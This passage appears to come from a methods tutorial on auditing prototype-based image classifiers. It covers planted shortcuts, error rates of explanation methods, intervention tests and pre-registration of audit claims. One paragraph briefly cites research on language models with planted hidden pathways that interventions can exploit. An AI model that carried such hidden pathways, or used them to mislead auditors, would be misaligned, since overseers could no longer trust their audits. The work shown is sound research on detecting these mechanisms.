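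None of the ten displayed stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, though two seemed to include part of it. Removing those two lowered accuracy on stop signs with the square from 100% to 21.6%. When Gautam and colleagues then refitted the final layer, accuracy on signs with the square rose to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The shortcut therefore survived the removal, evidently because the remaining prototypes also carried information about the square. An auditor who skipped the refitting might have attributed the shortcut to the two removed prototypes alone.

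In another version, the square appeared on only half of the training stop signs. That network recognized 100% of stop signs with the square and 94.6% of those without it. Removing two suspected prototypes barely changed either figure. These accuracies don't show whether the network relied on the square, so it would be a poor test of an audit until someone pasted the square onto other kinds of sign and checked whether the network classified them as stop signs.

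Synthetic images can also test the display. *FunnyBirds* (2023) uses artificial birds with known parts. Of 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet matched in test images, only 510 touched the same body part as the prototype's own patch, and 263 touched no part of the bird. *ProteinPNet* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for a prototype network trained on artificial data with planted patterns. The network reached 100% accuracy in every run, and its displayed maps always located the planted pattern for at least one class. Requiring only one class is lenient, although a network that can recognize one of two classes may not need to learn the other's pattern.

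### How often explanation methods give the wrong verdict

Most of these experiments used too few networks to estimate an error rate. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, however, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 200 networks for each of three planted marks, 100 to rely on the mark and 100 without it. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. They trained this classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The table gives its error rate on images of simple shapes, where guessing would give 50%.

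| Explanation shown to the judge | Small square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of important pixels | 20.1% | 16.9% | 28.3% |
| Most influential training examples | 11.3% | 11.9% | 20.5% |
| Extracted concepts | 28.5% | 29.3% | 25.6% |

The influential training examples are the closest to a case-based explanation, and they did best with all three marks. However, the judge had an advantage over a human auditor because it had practised on 140 labelled networks, half of them with the same mark.

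People do much worse. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Those who saw influential training images gave both the normal classifier and the one with a planted shortcut a median rating of 3. Warning them about possible shortcuts did not change either median. Of the three kinds of explanation, only one that tested named concepts led participants to reject the faulty classifier, and only when they had been warned. An explanation can therefore contain useful information that the user doesn't notice.

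Adebayo and colleagues also measured false alarms. When an image contained a hospital tag, maps of important pixels tended to highlight the tag even for networks that didn't rely on it. An auditor who tests only networks with planted shortcuts would miss these false alarms, because a method that always reports a shortcut would be right about every network tested.

The error rates of intervention tests depend heavily on which explanations are considered. In the digit experiments by Khanzadeh and colleagues, all 1,728 runs in which the true explanation was among the candidates ended in a correct certificate. When the networks bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, 97% of the runs that allowed internal interventions up to the highest cost limit ended in a wrong certificate. Random interventions contradicted the candidates in 97% of runs on the same networks, because they also tested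 predictions that all the candidates shared.

An auditor who keeps adjusting a prototype vector until the label changes also risks exploiting a route that the network never uses on real photographs. Liu and Chen found a similar problem in language models with planted hidden pathways. They ran 1.4 million interventions, including some from a method that searches for the internal change most likely to produce the desired answer. When the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal ranges, 81% to 100% of that method's successes on a pronoun task came mainly through those pathways.

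### From error rates to a verdict

Suppose an audit gives the verdict "uses its prototypes" to 90 of 100 networks that do use them and to 10 of 100 that only display them. If half of deployed networks use their prototypes, that verdict is right 90% of the time. If only one in ten does, then among 1,000 networks the audit gives the verdict correctly to 90 and incorrectly to another 90, so it is right half the time. The auditor should report both error rates, because the chance that a verdict is right also depends on how common each mechanism is.

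If an audit makes no mistakes on $n$ planted networks of one kind, its true error rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 14% for 20 networks and just under 5% for 60.

Even a large trial gives an optimistic estimate. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* warns psychologists that recovering known settings from simulated data is a best case, because the real process is probably more complex than any of their models. The same caution applies to an auditor working with photographs and trained networks.

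The table lists the verdicts that an audit can support.

| Pattern of results | Verdict it supports | Alternatives left open | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images near a prototype's source have larger leads than matched images, and an ordinary classifier shows no such difference | Closeness to that case matters | The source photograph may have shaped the feature extractor | Replace the prototype vector with a matched patch |
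| The matched patch removes the advantage | The stored case affects decisions | The replacement may be unusual in some other way | Try several matched patches, then retrain without the photograph |
| Random patches change many labels, matched patches change few | The network needs that kind of part, but not that case | The matched patches may be almost identical to the original in latent space | Measure the distances and use patches further away |
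| The prototype formula fits well | None about the displayed prototypes | A linear rule could give the same outputs | Move the prototype vectors and compare the predicted changes |
| Moving the vectors changes the leads as predicted | The network uses its prototype vectors | Another route may also contribute | Compare the size of the change with the full prediction |
| Changing one displayed prototype has no effect | That prototype isn't necessary for these decisions | Other prototypes may replace it, or the change may be too small | Change groups, and try the same edit on a planted network that uses its prototypes |
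| The vector affects decisions, but editing the displayed patch doesn't change its score | The picture is misleading | The edit may leave the relevant property intact | Change colour, texture and shape separately |
| Verdicts differ between training runs | None about the design as a whole | The runs may differ, or the audit may be unreliable | Repeat the audit on planted networks, then audit the network in use |

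### What to fix in advance and report

The auditor should write down the following before testing the real network:

- the exact claim, including whether it concerns one decision, one class or the whole network
- the candidate mechanisms, with at least one that ignores the displayed prototypes
- the feature space, the images and the rule for matching them
- each intervention, its replacement value and the change that each candidate predicts
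- the smallest effect that would matter, and the rule for stopping
- the results that would count as undecided

The stopping rule belongs on this list because it can affect how often an audit accepts false claims. He and colleagues tested claims that a certain number of attention heads (components of a transformer) were enough to carry an answer on a given share of prompts. Using 100 prompts per claim, they accepted 12% of false claims, and 38% of those that were false by at most two percentage points. When they instead kept collecting data until the evidence reached a preset level, they accepted false claims in 163 of 171,000 audits.

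They also show the danger of choosing sets of heads and judging them on the same data. The search's own estimates of how well each set worked supported 151 of the 855 false claims. An auditor who searches for the most influential prototypes should measure their influence on photographs that the search didn't use.

Researchers can use a small pilot to predict how much testing a claim will need. He et al. registered their claims about seven language models, and the number of interventions they predicted each claim would need, before running the final tests. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of those.

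The finished report should give the size of each effect with its uncertainty, the results for every planned test, and any tests added later. It should list the planted networks by mechanism, with the number of right, wrong and undecided verdicts for each. Undecided verdicts need their own column because leaving the hard networks undecided could otherwise lower the audit's error rate.
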